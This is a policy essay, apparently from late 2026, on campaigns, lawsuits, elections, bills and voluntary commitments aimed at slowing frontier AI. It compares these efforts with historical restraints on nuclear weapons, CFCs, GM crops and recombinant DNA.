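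On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is not legally binding (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

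A White House body called the Super Intelligence Force met for the first time in October. It commissioned a report on risks from AI, including cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control over models, and ordered work on a system for reporting incidents. It has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law.

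### Proposals to delay superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. It recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*. Under its proposal, the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown", and companies in several countries would develop their models gradually and openly. They would publish everything except the model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a model.

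One of the six authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. Vice President JD Vance read the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. But the group's members control no laboratory or agency, and Kokotajlo said it was worth recommending the right policy "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen".

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter that year that the letter had more than 50,000 signatures.

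### Protests, from marches to hunger strikes

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI, one of the oldest AI protest groups, in the Netherlands in 2023. It wants a treaty that halts the training of the most powerful general-purpose models until developers can show the models are safe. Its members lobby legislators and hold small, lawful demonstrations. The group began with a handful of people in Brussels and has since built chapters in several countries. In August 2025, 60 British legislators signed its letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a safety promise.

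A broader coalition, Irreplaceable, launched in the United States in August 2026. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions founded it to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and press for federal legislation. It organised a walkout on 20 October under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". The coalition eventually listed 22 partners, including the Sunrise Movement, Women's March, National Nurses United and the consumer group Public Citizen. Only a few, such as Stop the AI Race, work mainly on AI.

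The organisers complained of stolen work, lost jobs, surveillance and damage to the climate, as well as the risk of extinction. The range of complaints helps explain how they recruited so many partners, but people who join over jobs or privacy may be satisfied with rules that do nothing to slow frontier models.

Activists rallied across 50 American cities and college campuses, according to KQED's *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). About two dozen people came to the rally at OpenAI's San Francisco office. One rally can't show the national turnout, but Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, also counted about two dozen people at an earlier rally in September. Large crowds had not yet appeared outside the companies' offices.

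Some activists have turned to riskier tactics. Police arrested demonstrators at Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November, the day the company went public, according to *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026). *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (Katsuyama, 2026) reports that AI researchers were among the protesters.

Four days later Elliot Callender, aged 22, began a hunger strike outside the same building. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that he listed eight conditions and promised to stop if Anthropic met any one of them. One is an end to work on recursive self-improvement, according to Davis's *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (2026). Another is that Anthropic spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty.

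The strike reached its tenth day on 2 December. In *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, Pho (2026) found a gap between the urgency AI safety advocates attribute to the danger and their willingness to take drastic measures.

### The lawsuit to stop new models

On 12 November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

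The suit relies on California's unfair competition law. The plaintiffs allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computer systems. They cite as evidence cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own statements that AI could destroy humanity.

The nonprofits also say that they had to divert money and staff from other work to deal with the harms. This matters because private plaintiffs can sue under the law only if they have lost money or property. Even if the court accepts the claim, it would still have to decide whether a state law on unfair business practices can justify halting an entire line of research.

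### Opposition to data centres

Residents who oppose data centres often have different motives from AI campaigners. A data centre can use large amounts of electricity and water, and its neighbours may object to noise, higher bills or the loss of farmland. Many would object to the same building if it stored films instead of AI models. Unlike most AI campaigners, they can also influence a local decision before construction starts.

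Data Center Watch, a project that tracks opposition to data centers, counted $18 billion of American projects blocked and $46 billion delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. In the November 2026 elections, local voters voted against the industry on 40 of 41 ballot measures in ten states, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). Almost half of the measures were in Ohio, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

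These votes do not limit what companies may train. A developer that loses one site can look for another, so local opposition will slow frontier AI only if it makes computing power scarce across the country. It may have more effect by showing politicians that voters of both parties will oppose the industry.

### Polls and the midterm elections

In the NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a "crucial" or "major" factor in their vote. Because the question combined the two subjects, the result does not separate voters worried about superintelligence from voters worried about their electricity bills. Voters could also call several issues major, so the poll does not show how high they rank AI against prices or health care.

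Two other surveys suggest support for slower development. AP-NORC reported in October that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. A poll for the news outlet Transformer found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown. Neither finding shows that people would change their vote over the issue.

On 7 October, the progressive group Guardrails Action warned politicians to expect "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to AI safety regulation (Gold 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). Its allied super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, campaigned against candidates of both parties in competitive districts (Curi 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Another super PAC, Tomorrow Together, spent $2.5 million on advertisements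 against two Republican senators (Gold 2026, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*).

Gage's figures put total spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million, of which $44.4 million came from committees that favour regulation.

| Network | Main backers | Results in November |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (against most regulation) | Investors at Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Lost three competitive races; won safe seats and one Florida district |
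| Public First (for regulation) | Anthropic, which gave $40 million to its nonprofit arm | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance (for regulation) | AI industry employees; teachers' and professors' unions | All five of its targets lost |
| Tomorrow Together (for regulation) | Led by former Democratic campaign staff | All six of its targets lost |

Only part of the money for regulation counts as grassroots pressure. Anthropic's $40 million was an elite initiative, though it supported some of the protesters' demands.

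The industry's side had been weakening for weeks. Leading the Future started in 2025 with more than $100 million but reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026 (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

The results do not show that AI decided any of these races. The lists for Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together share one senator, so they include ten defeated candidates, not eleven. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Public First supported candidates of both parties, whose results mostly followed their party's. Party mattered more than either network's position on AI in one Florida district, where the Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First.

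The elections weakened the idea that politicians must fear the industry's money. They also gave Democrats, many of whom had campaigned for regulation, control of both houses of Congress from January 2027.

### The bills before Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have made the strongest demand in Congress, a bill introduced in September to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Wu's *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (2026) reports that Sanders told candidates to start talking about the subject. In late November a congresswoman asked how many more AI engineers and scientists would have to warn of catastrophe before Congress acted (Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, 2026).

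*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three less drastic proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside companies and test models even before internal use. The regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research.
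- The MONITOR Act would require a government licence before a company released an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing.
- The FRONTIER Act also relies on independent testers, but it sets no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, but it is still a discussion draft. Most of its provisions would take effect 18 months after it became law, but the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

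Any of these bills would also have to get past the president. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that the Trump administration prefers light-touch regulation, so a bill may need to survive a veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, which would require many Republican votes. Trump has said he is open to more guardrails, so a veto is not certain.

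### Binding, voluntary and proposed limits

The following rules were binding on 5 December 2026:

- The EU AI Act contains duties to report serious incidents. OpenAI told European regulators about the July break-in, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* carries the doubtful ending "If We're Lucky".
- Several American states require AI companies to publish their safety practices. Anthropic supports these laws but argues in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone is no longer enough.
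- The US government can use export controls to restrict access to a model, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Companies have accepted other limits voluntarily:

- Six companies signed the White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The 31 December deadline for hiring auditors probably has no firmer legal basis.
- Anthropic admits embedded evaluators and applies its 14-day speed limit.
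- OpenAI keeps its frontier training off the live internet.

The rest is only proposed:

- Members of Congress have drafted the SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills and the Sanders–Casar ban.
- Amodei wants a legal wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days between a much stronger model and its use in building the next.
- The nonprofits suing in San Francisco want a court order against new models.
- The employees' international effort, the AI Futures Project's delay to 2040 and Britain's Manchester Compact all need agreement between governments.

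## What the past cases imply for frontier AI

People often cite history when they argue about limits on frontier AI. Campaigners for a halt point to the nuclear freeze and the ozone treaty, while doubters point to the printing press and electricity. Those who think limits are possible also disagree about how to achieve them. Some rely on a mass movement, some want experts and company insiders to lead, and some think neither can succeed without the other.

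### The case for a mass movement

In *Freeze AI!*, an article in The Nation, Lovely (2026) argues that opponents of advanced AI can copy the nuclear freeze campaign instead of inventing a strategy. Forsberg wrote in 1980 that most people avoided campaigns against single weapons, which involved technical arguments and asked only one side to give something up. She predicted that a halt binding both countries would "attract overwhelming popular support". The proposal did, and it united people who otherwise agreed on little, such as pacifists and retired admirals, or trade unions and advocates of a balanced budget. Lovely adds that Reagan's government helped the movement by sounding reckless, as when one defence official said that everyone would survive a nuclear war "if there are enough shovels to go around".

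The freeze campaign is good evidence about how to win supporters but weaker evidence about how to get a technology restricted, because it never achieved a freeze.

PauseAI's argument starts from politicians' incentives. At a conference in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support, according to da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. Fournes is PauseAI's chief executive. The two argue that experts have already made a convincing case, and that politicians do not act on it because no organised group of voters would reward them. In their view, an international pause needs five things:

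- a public mandate so visible that leaders gain by signing
- agreement among elites that pausing is the responsible choice
- enough political will in several major powers to make refusal unattractive
- a technical and legal framework that is ready to use
- an organisation that can turn a sudden event into political action.

PauseAI hopes to supply the mandate, the political will and the organisation. It leaves elite agreement and the technical framework mostly to experts and policy groups. So even PauseAI does not think a movement would be enough, though it sees a movement as the part most clearly missing.

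One politician's remark is weak evidence for this, since asking for more public support is also a polite way to decline. The movement is still small. The largest AI safety protest that da Rui and Fournes report drew 300 people in London, though PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 in three years.

PauseAI's *Theory of Change* argues that no country is likely to pause alone, because each fears losing the race. It cites the treaties on CFCs and blinding laser weapons as proof that governments can ban a technology together. Both bans were easier to agree on than an AI pause, because chemical companies had other products to sell and armies could manage without lasers that blind people.

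### The case for expert leadership

Many people who work on AI safety doubt that a mass movement would help. According to da Rui and Fournes, who disagree with them, their main worries are that public opinion may have little influence on such a technical decision, and that a large movement might lose its focus on catastrophic risk, split along party lines or turn against AI in general. They fear it could then produce rules as badly aimed as Germany's nuclear phase-out. On this view, the people who understand the systems should design the limits and persuade officials directly, much as Amodei has tried to do with his plan for legislation.

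The recombinant DNA pause is the natural precedent. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the American research organisation RAND, attributes the pause's success to a fairly small community of researchers who shared values and agreed that the risks were real. They also worked with physical materials such as cell cultures, which laws and inspectors can control more easily than software.

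The same approach later failed in the same field. In 2015 scientists called for a halt to editing human embryos in ways that children would inherit. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. Other researchers had known of the project and not stopped it. A Chinese court sentenced the scientist to three years in prison. When scientists proposed a global moratorium in 2019, many of their leading colleagues called it unnecessary. By then many more people had the tools, and they disagreed about ethics as well as safety.

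Vermeer found in 2024 that AI researchers lacked the agreement about risks that biologists had in 1974. The employees' letter of July 2026 suggests that agreement has grown, but its signatories did not promise to stop anything themselves.

PauseAI has tried to prevent the drift its critics fear. Its national chapters must follow a common charter, and the central organisation can withdraw their right to use the name. It also keeps its distance from general anti-AI campaigns and refuses to ally with groups it expects to encourage violence. These rules may keep PauseAI focused, but they bind only its members and not the much broader Irreplaceable coalition, which already has several other causes.

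### Harrison's comparison of six technologies

Harrison's *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023) makes the main historical argument that experts and protesters help each other. Harrison wrote it to test the claim that nobody can hold back a powerful technology, and spent two to five hours researching each case.

To find what was driving each technology, Harrison first asked who was developing it and how valuable it was to science, governments, companies and the public. Harrison also asked about people's reasons for restraint, such as whether they feared a catastrophe and whether there had been a warning shot. Harrison then chose six technologies that resembled AI in some of these ways and had attracted protest or public advocacy. The estimates show how many percentage points protest added to the chance of each outcome.

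| Technology | Outcome | Added by protest |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels | Stricter British climate targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Geoengineering | Cancellation of SCoPEx | 30–60 |
| Geoengineering | Cancellation of SPICE | 10–30 |
| GM crops | Europe's halt on approvals | 30–50 |
| Nuclear weapons | Reagan's turn towards arms control | 20–40 |
| Nuclear weapons | The treaties that followed | 5–15 |
| Nuclear weapons | Kazakhstan gives up its arsenal | 5–15 |
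| Nuclear weapons | Sweden abandons its programme | 1–15 |
| Nuclear power | Germany's phase-out | 10–30 |
| CFCs | National bans in the late 1970s | 5–25 |
| CFCs | Stricter international rules from 1990 | 1–10 |

Harrison gives two examples of experts and protesters helping each other, CFCs and Kazakhstan. In 1989 a Kazakh movement led by the poet Olzhas Suleimenov forced the Soviet authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests planned there that year, and the test site closed two years later. Kazakhstan still had a large nuclear arsenal after independence. A network of American and Soviet specialists had persuaded two US senators to create a programme that paid for dismantling such weapons, and Kazakhstan had given them up by 1995. The protesters clearly affected testing, but their effect on the later decision to disarm is harder to show because they had campaigned mainly against the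 tests.

Some activists share Harrison's view. *Announcing Humans in Control*, a statement by an American grassroots group, says that public pressure alone will not be enough and that policy work, technical expertise and diplomacy matter too.

Harrison's estimates of how much protest mattered give a clear ranking only where their ranges do not overlap. The lowest estimate for Europe's GM halt is 30 points and the highest for the later ozone rules is 10, so Harrison clearly thinks protest mattered more to the GM halt. The ranges for Germany's phase-out and the early CFC bans overlap too much for us to rank those two cases.

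The highest estimates in the table are for decisions that a single government, a university or the European Union could make. Neither estimate for international agreements is above 15 points, which is discouraging for anyone who wants a global pause.

These numbers do not measure how often protest succeeds, because Harrison looked for technologies that people had restrained. The essay calls them confidence intervals, which are normally calculated from data, but these are judgements. The estimate of 30 to 50 points for GM crops also does not transfer to AI, because it depends on European supermarkets and an approval procedure that AI does not have.

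If AI might kill everyone, even five points would matter a great deal, but so would any chance that pressure makes the outcome worse, which Harrison did not estimate. One reader, Geoffrey Miller, pointed out that some of the protests had misguided aims, including those against nuclear power and GM crops. He and Harrison agreed that campaigners can still learn tactics from these protests.

The comparison with biotechnology is out of date on political spending. In 2023 Harrison thought that AI companies probably spent less on lobbying than biotechnology companies had, which was more than $140 million in the United States between 1998 and 2003. But the super PAC network Leading the Future alone started with more than $100 million in 2025.

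### The case that no limit will last

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, argued in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that AI is a general-purpose technology, which spreads through the whole economy and leads to further inventions. For such technologies, he wrote, "proliferation is the default". The Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727, Japan's rulers shut out the world for almost 300 years, and imperial China refused British manufactured goods, but all three eventually gave way. Suleyman treats nuclear weapons as a partial exception because they are extremely hard to make. The book therefore recommends a huge programme of safety research and does not propose slowing AI down.

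Harrison replies that these restrictions took a very long time to fail. The Ottoman delay in adopting the printing press lasted more than 250 years after Gutenberg, long enough to count as a lasting constraint. Suleyman's examples show that restraint eventually ends, but people who want a pause to make AI safe need it to last only years or decades.

Harrison also thinks electricity and printing are the wrong comparisons, because individual inventors developed them, whereas a few large companies are building frontier AI while their governments compete. This is a fair objection to Suleyman's examples, though it does not show that AI is easier to restrain. A few companies are easier to regulate than many inventors, but competing governments are less likely to regulate them.

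Others accept that governments might agree on a pause but doubt that anyone could check compliance. When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that some senior American officials still refused to believe the test had happened, and predicts that there will be no equivalent of those filters for AI.

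The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that a pause would come too late because some developers publish "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and which cannot be recalled afterward. The article adds that American power did more than treaties to limit nuclear weapons, because allies under American protection did not need their own and hostile states such as North Korea ignored the rules. The point about downloads is correct for models already published, but a limit on training could still stop more capable ones if it covered every developer able to build them.

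### Is the nuclear freeze a good model?

In *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, Rothman (2026), a writer at the conservative magazine National Review, criticised campaigners against AI who take the nuclear freeze as their guide. Rothman called them the most dogmatic opponents of AI and cited Krauthammer's verdict that the freeze was "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Krauthammer objected to the loss of bargaining leverage.

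A related criticism is that protest works only on governments that allow it. *Against the New Republican Isolationism*, a Claremont Review of Books article by a minor participant in the 1983 dispute over missiles in Europe, describes how the Soviet Union tried to persuade Western publics that responding to its SS-20 missiles would be a provocation. American campaigners against AI can pressure Washington but hardly Beijing. PauseAI lists "West pauses, China wins" among the ways its movement could fail. It asks for a binding treaty for that reason, but it has no organised presence in Asia.

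Defenders of the freeze point to what happened next. Irreplaceable tells its supporters that experts called the idea naive, that a million people marched, and that "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". Sojourners, a Christian magazine, writes that movements were able to "force" Reagan's government to change its policies and negotiate. Both accounts leave out Gorbachev's concessions and the American missiles that helped produce them.

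Both sides could be right, because Rothman's side is judging the policy and the defenders are judging the campaign. A freeze in 1982 might have been a poor agreement even though the demand for it pushed officials towards a better one. Similarly, a campaign for a complete halt to AI might lead to inspections or a licensing law.

Krauthammer's argument is also less convincing for AI than for missiles. The United States could deploy missiles, trade them away and then destroy them. Building a more powerful model to gain leverage is riskier if the main danger comes from developing it. And once someone has copied or published a model, no treaty can get rid of it.

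### What studies of historical comparisons found

Two studies suggest that no single precedent fits AI. Vermeer compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concluded that the best guide depends on how AI develops. Nuclear controls are relevant if dangerous systems need enormous resources and equipment that inspectors can monitor. The norms of genetic engineering may be a better guide if such systems become cheap and widely available. The internet's open standards would suit AI that posed little risk.

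Vermeer uses the case of encryption to warn against any AI policy that depends mainly on controlling files such as model weights. The US government tried to stop strong encryption software from spreading abroad, but export controls failed because people could easily copy the software, and free-speech law made restrictions on publishing it doubtful.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but most of those also stress the model's limits. Hatz finds that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts, warnings about what will not work and examples of ambitious proposals that governments once took seriously.

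The Baruch Plan of 1946 was an ambitious American proposal for an international body to control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. China could object to Amodei's proposals on similar grounds, since they combine cooperation on safety with continued export controls.

Hatz also notes that nuclear weapons are only one case, which is a basic limit of such research. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons may also mislead people about the kind of danger they face. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, warns that equating AI with the sudden effects of nuclear war encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

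### How AI differs from the four main cases

The last column of the table names the position that each feature of AI favours.

| | Recombinant DNA | CFCs | GM crops in Europe | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | A few laboratories | A few large firms | A few seed companies | Mainly two governments | A few companies, with others close behind | Experts and public together |
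| Substitutes | Other experiments | New chemicals, often from the same firms | Ordinary crops | Existing weapons | Existing models | No lasting limit, weakly |
| Visible damage | None | Ozone hole, from 1985 | None shown | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Break-ins by AI systems | Experts |
| Benefit to users | None yet | Moderate | Almost none for shoppers | No ordinary users | Large | No lasting limit |
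| State rivalry | Weak | Commercial | Commercial | Intense | Intense | No lasting limit |
| Verification | Hard, but funders had influence | Air samples | Laboratory tests | Tests and missiles detectable | Chips easier to track than software | No lasting limit, for now |
| Speed of change | Fast | Slow | Moderate | Slow | Very fast | Experts |
| Veto points | Funding agency | Few | Many | Congress and both governments | Few in law; chip suppliers | Mass movement |

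Because only a few companies lead frontier AI, experts have few executives to persuade and campaigners have well-known brands to target, as earlier campaigners did with European supermarkets. This advantage will shrink if more developers catch up.

Harrison argues that AI companies are unlikely to accept a phase-out because nothing could replace frontier models, whereas DuPont could sell new chemicals. This is a good objection to a ban on AI but a weaker one to a freeze, which would let companies keep selling the models they have. They would lose future growth, but if the freeze bound all of them, none would lose customers to a rival with a better model.

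AI's benefit to users is a more serious obstacle. Europeans refused GM food so readily because it offered them almost nothing. AI already helps people with their work, and they may hope that better models will cure diseases. Public support for a slower pace could fall once voters see a specific benefit delayed.

Rival states reached nuclear agreements, but several collapsed while the danger remained. AI may be even harder to restrict, because governments and companies can always find a use for a more capable model, whereas a bigger bomb has no military use beyond a certain size.

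Doubts about verification are strongest for software and weakest for hardware. According to Hatz, Baker argued in 2023 that checking an AI agreement might be no harder than checking past nuclear ones if inspectors focused on chips and governments prepared the methods in advance. Other researchers reply that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that a trained model can spread without the chips that made it. The doubters have an advantage while no government has tested such a system on a large scale, but they could lose it.

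The speed of AI development favours experts because they can act first. Governments took five years after the Vienna Convention to agree to phase out CFCs, whereas a company can stop a training run on the day it decides to.

The case for grassroots campaigning is strongest where a veto point exists. Opponents of GM crops in Europe needed only to block approvals. American law requires no approval for a new AI model, so opponents must first get a law passed, which takes votes. PauseAI has identified another possible veto point in the chip supply. Nvidia designs virtually all the chips used for training, TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML. If any one of these companies stopped, the rest of the industry would stop too, or at least stop growing. But each earns a great deal from AI, so it would probably stop only if a government ordered it to.

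### Observations that would settle the disagreements

People who favour a mass movement and people who favour expert leadership disagree about whether politicians and executives will act without public pressure. In 2026 AI employees and chief executives called for a slower pace before any large crowds had gathered, which supports the case for expert leadership. Truthout's *Reviving the Nuclear Disarmament Movement* recalls that some politicians were likewise "a bit too eager" to take the nuclear freeze to Congress before the public had fully mobilised. But calls and resolutions require little of the people who back them, and Congress has passed no binding limit on AI.

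A fair test would compare legislators who have heard the same expert briefings, some from places with active campaigns and some from places without. If both groups voted for binding limits at similar rates, that would suggest the campaigns were unnecessary. Researchers would need to know each legislator's position beforehand, because activists often organise where politicians already sympathise.

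People also disagree about whether a warning shot has to come first. da Rui and Fournes think a pause would almost certainly need some event to break political inertia, though they do not predict a pause. Harrison points out that the events that turned Europeans against GM food did not have to be catastrophes. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was arguably a small warning shot, and it seems to have alarmed insiders more than the public. If a country limited the training of frontier models before AI had caused any widely visible disaster, that would show that a large warning shot is not necessary. A disaster with no limit following within a year or two would show that a warning shot is not enough.

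People also disagree about whether one country's limits would hold. PauseAI expects governments to refuse to pause alone, and Amodei fears that authoritarian states would take the lead. The American ban on CFC sprays offers some hope, because it stayed in force even though it took away much of American producers' home market. It also gave DuPont a reason to want a treaty that would bind its competitors. American AI companies under a domestic limit might lobby for a treaty for the same reason.

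Comparing the gap between American and Chinese models before and after an American delay of several months would help show whether the delay slowed the whole field. If the gap shrank by about the length of the delay, the United States would have lost its lead without slowing the field. If the gap stayed about the same, Chinese progress probably depends on following the American companies, and slowing the leaders would slow everyone.

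Supporters of company-led rules have to show that such rules would bind the companies that write them. *Strange Stability* (2026), an essay comparing nuclear and AI debates, warns that the media's admiration for whistleblowers sometimes lets insiders keep profiting from an industry they mildly criticise. Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause unilaterally seven months before Amodei called for a slowdown. The biologists of 1974 kept their promise, but they depended on a public agency for funding and had no products to sell.

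The best evidence that voluntary limits hold would be a company obeying its own rule while a rival was about to overtake it, as confirmed by outside evaluators. Anthropic's 14-day wait could provide an early test, although two weeks may be too small a sacrifice to prove much. A company that waited the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants, before any law required it, would provide much stronger evidence. If it shortened the wait as soon as a competitor moved ahead, that would strongly suggest such limits need legal force.
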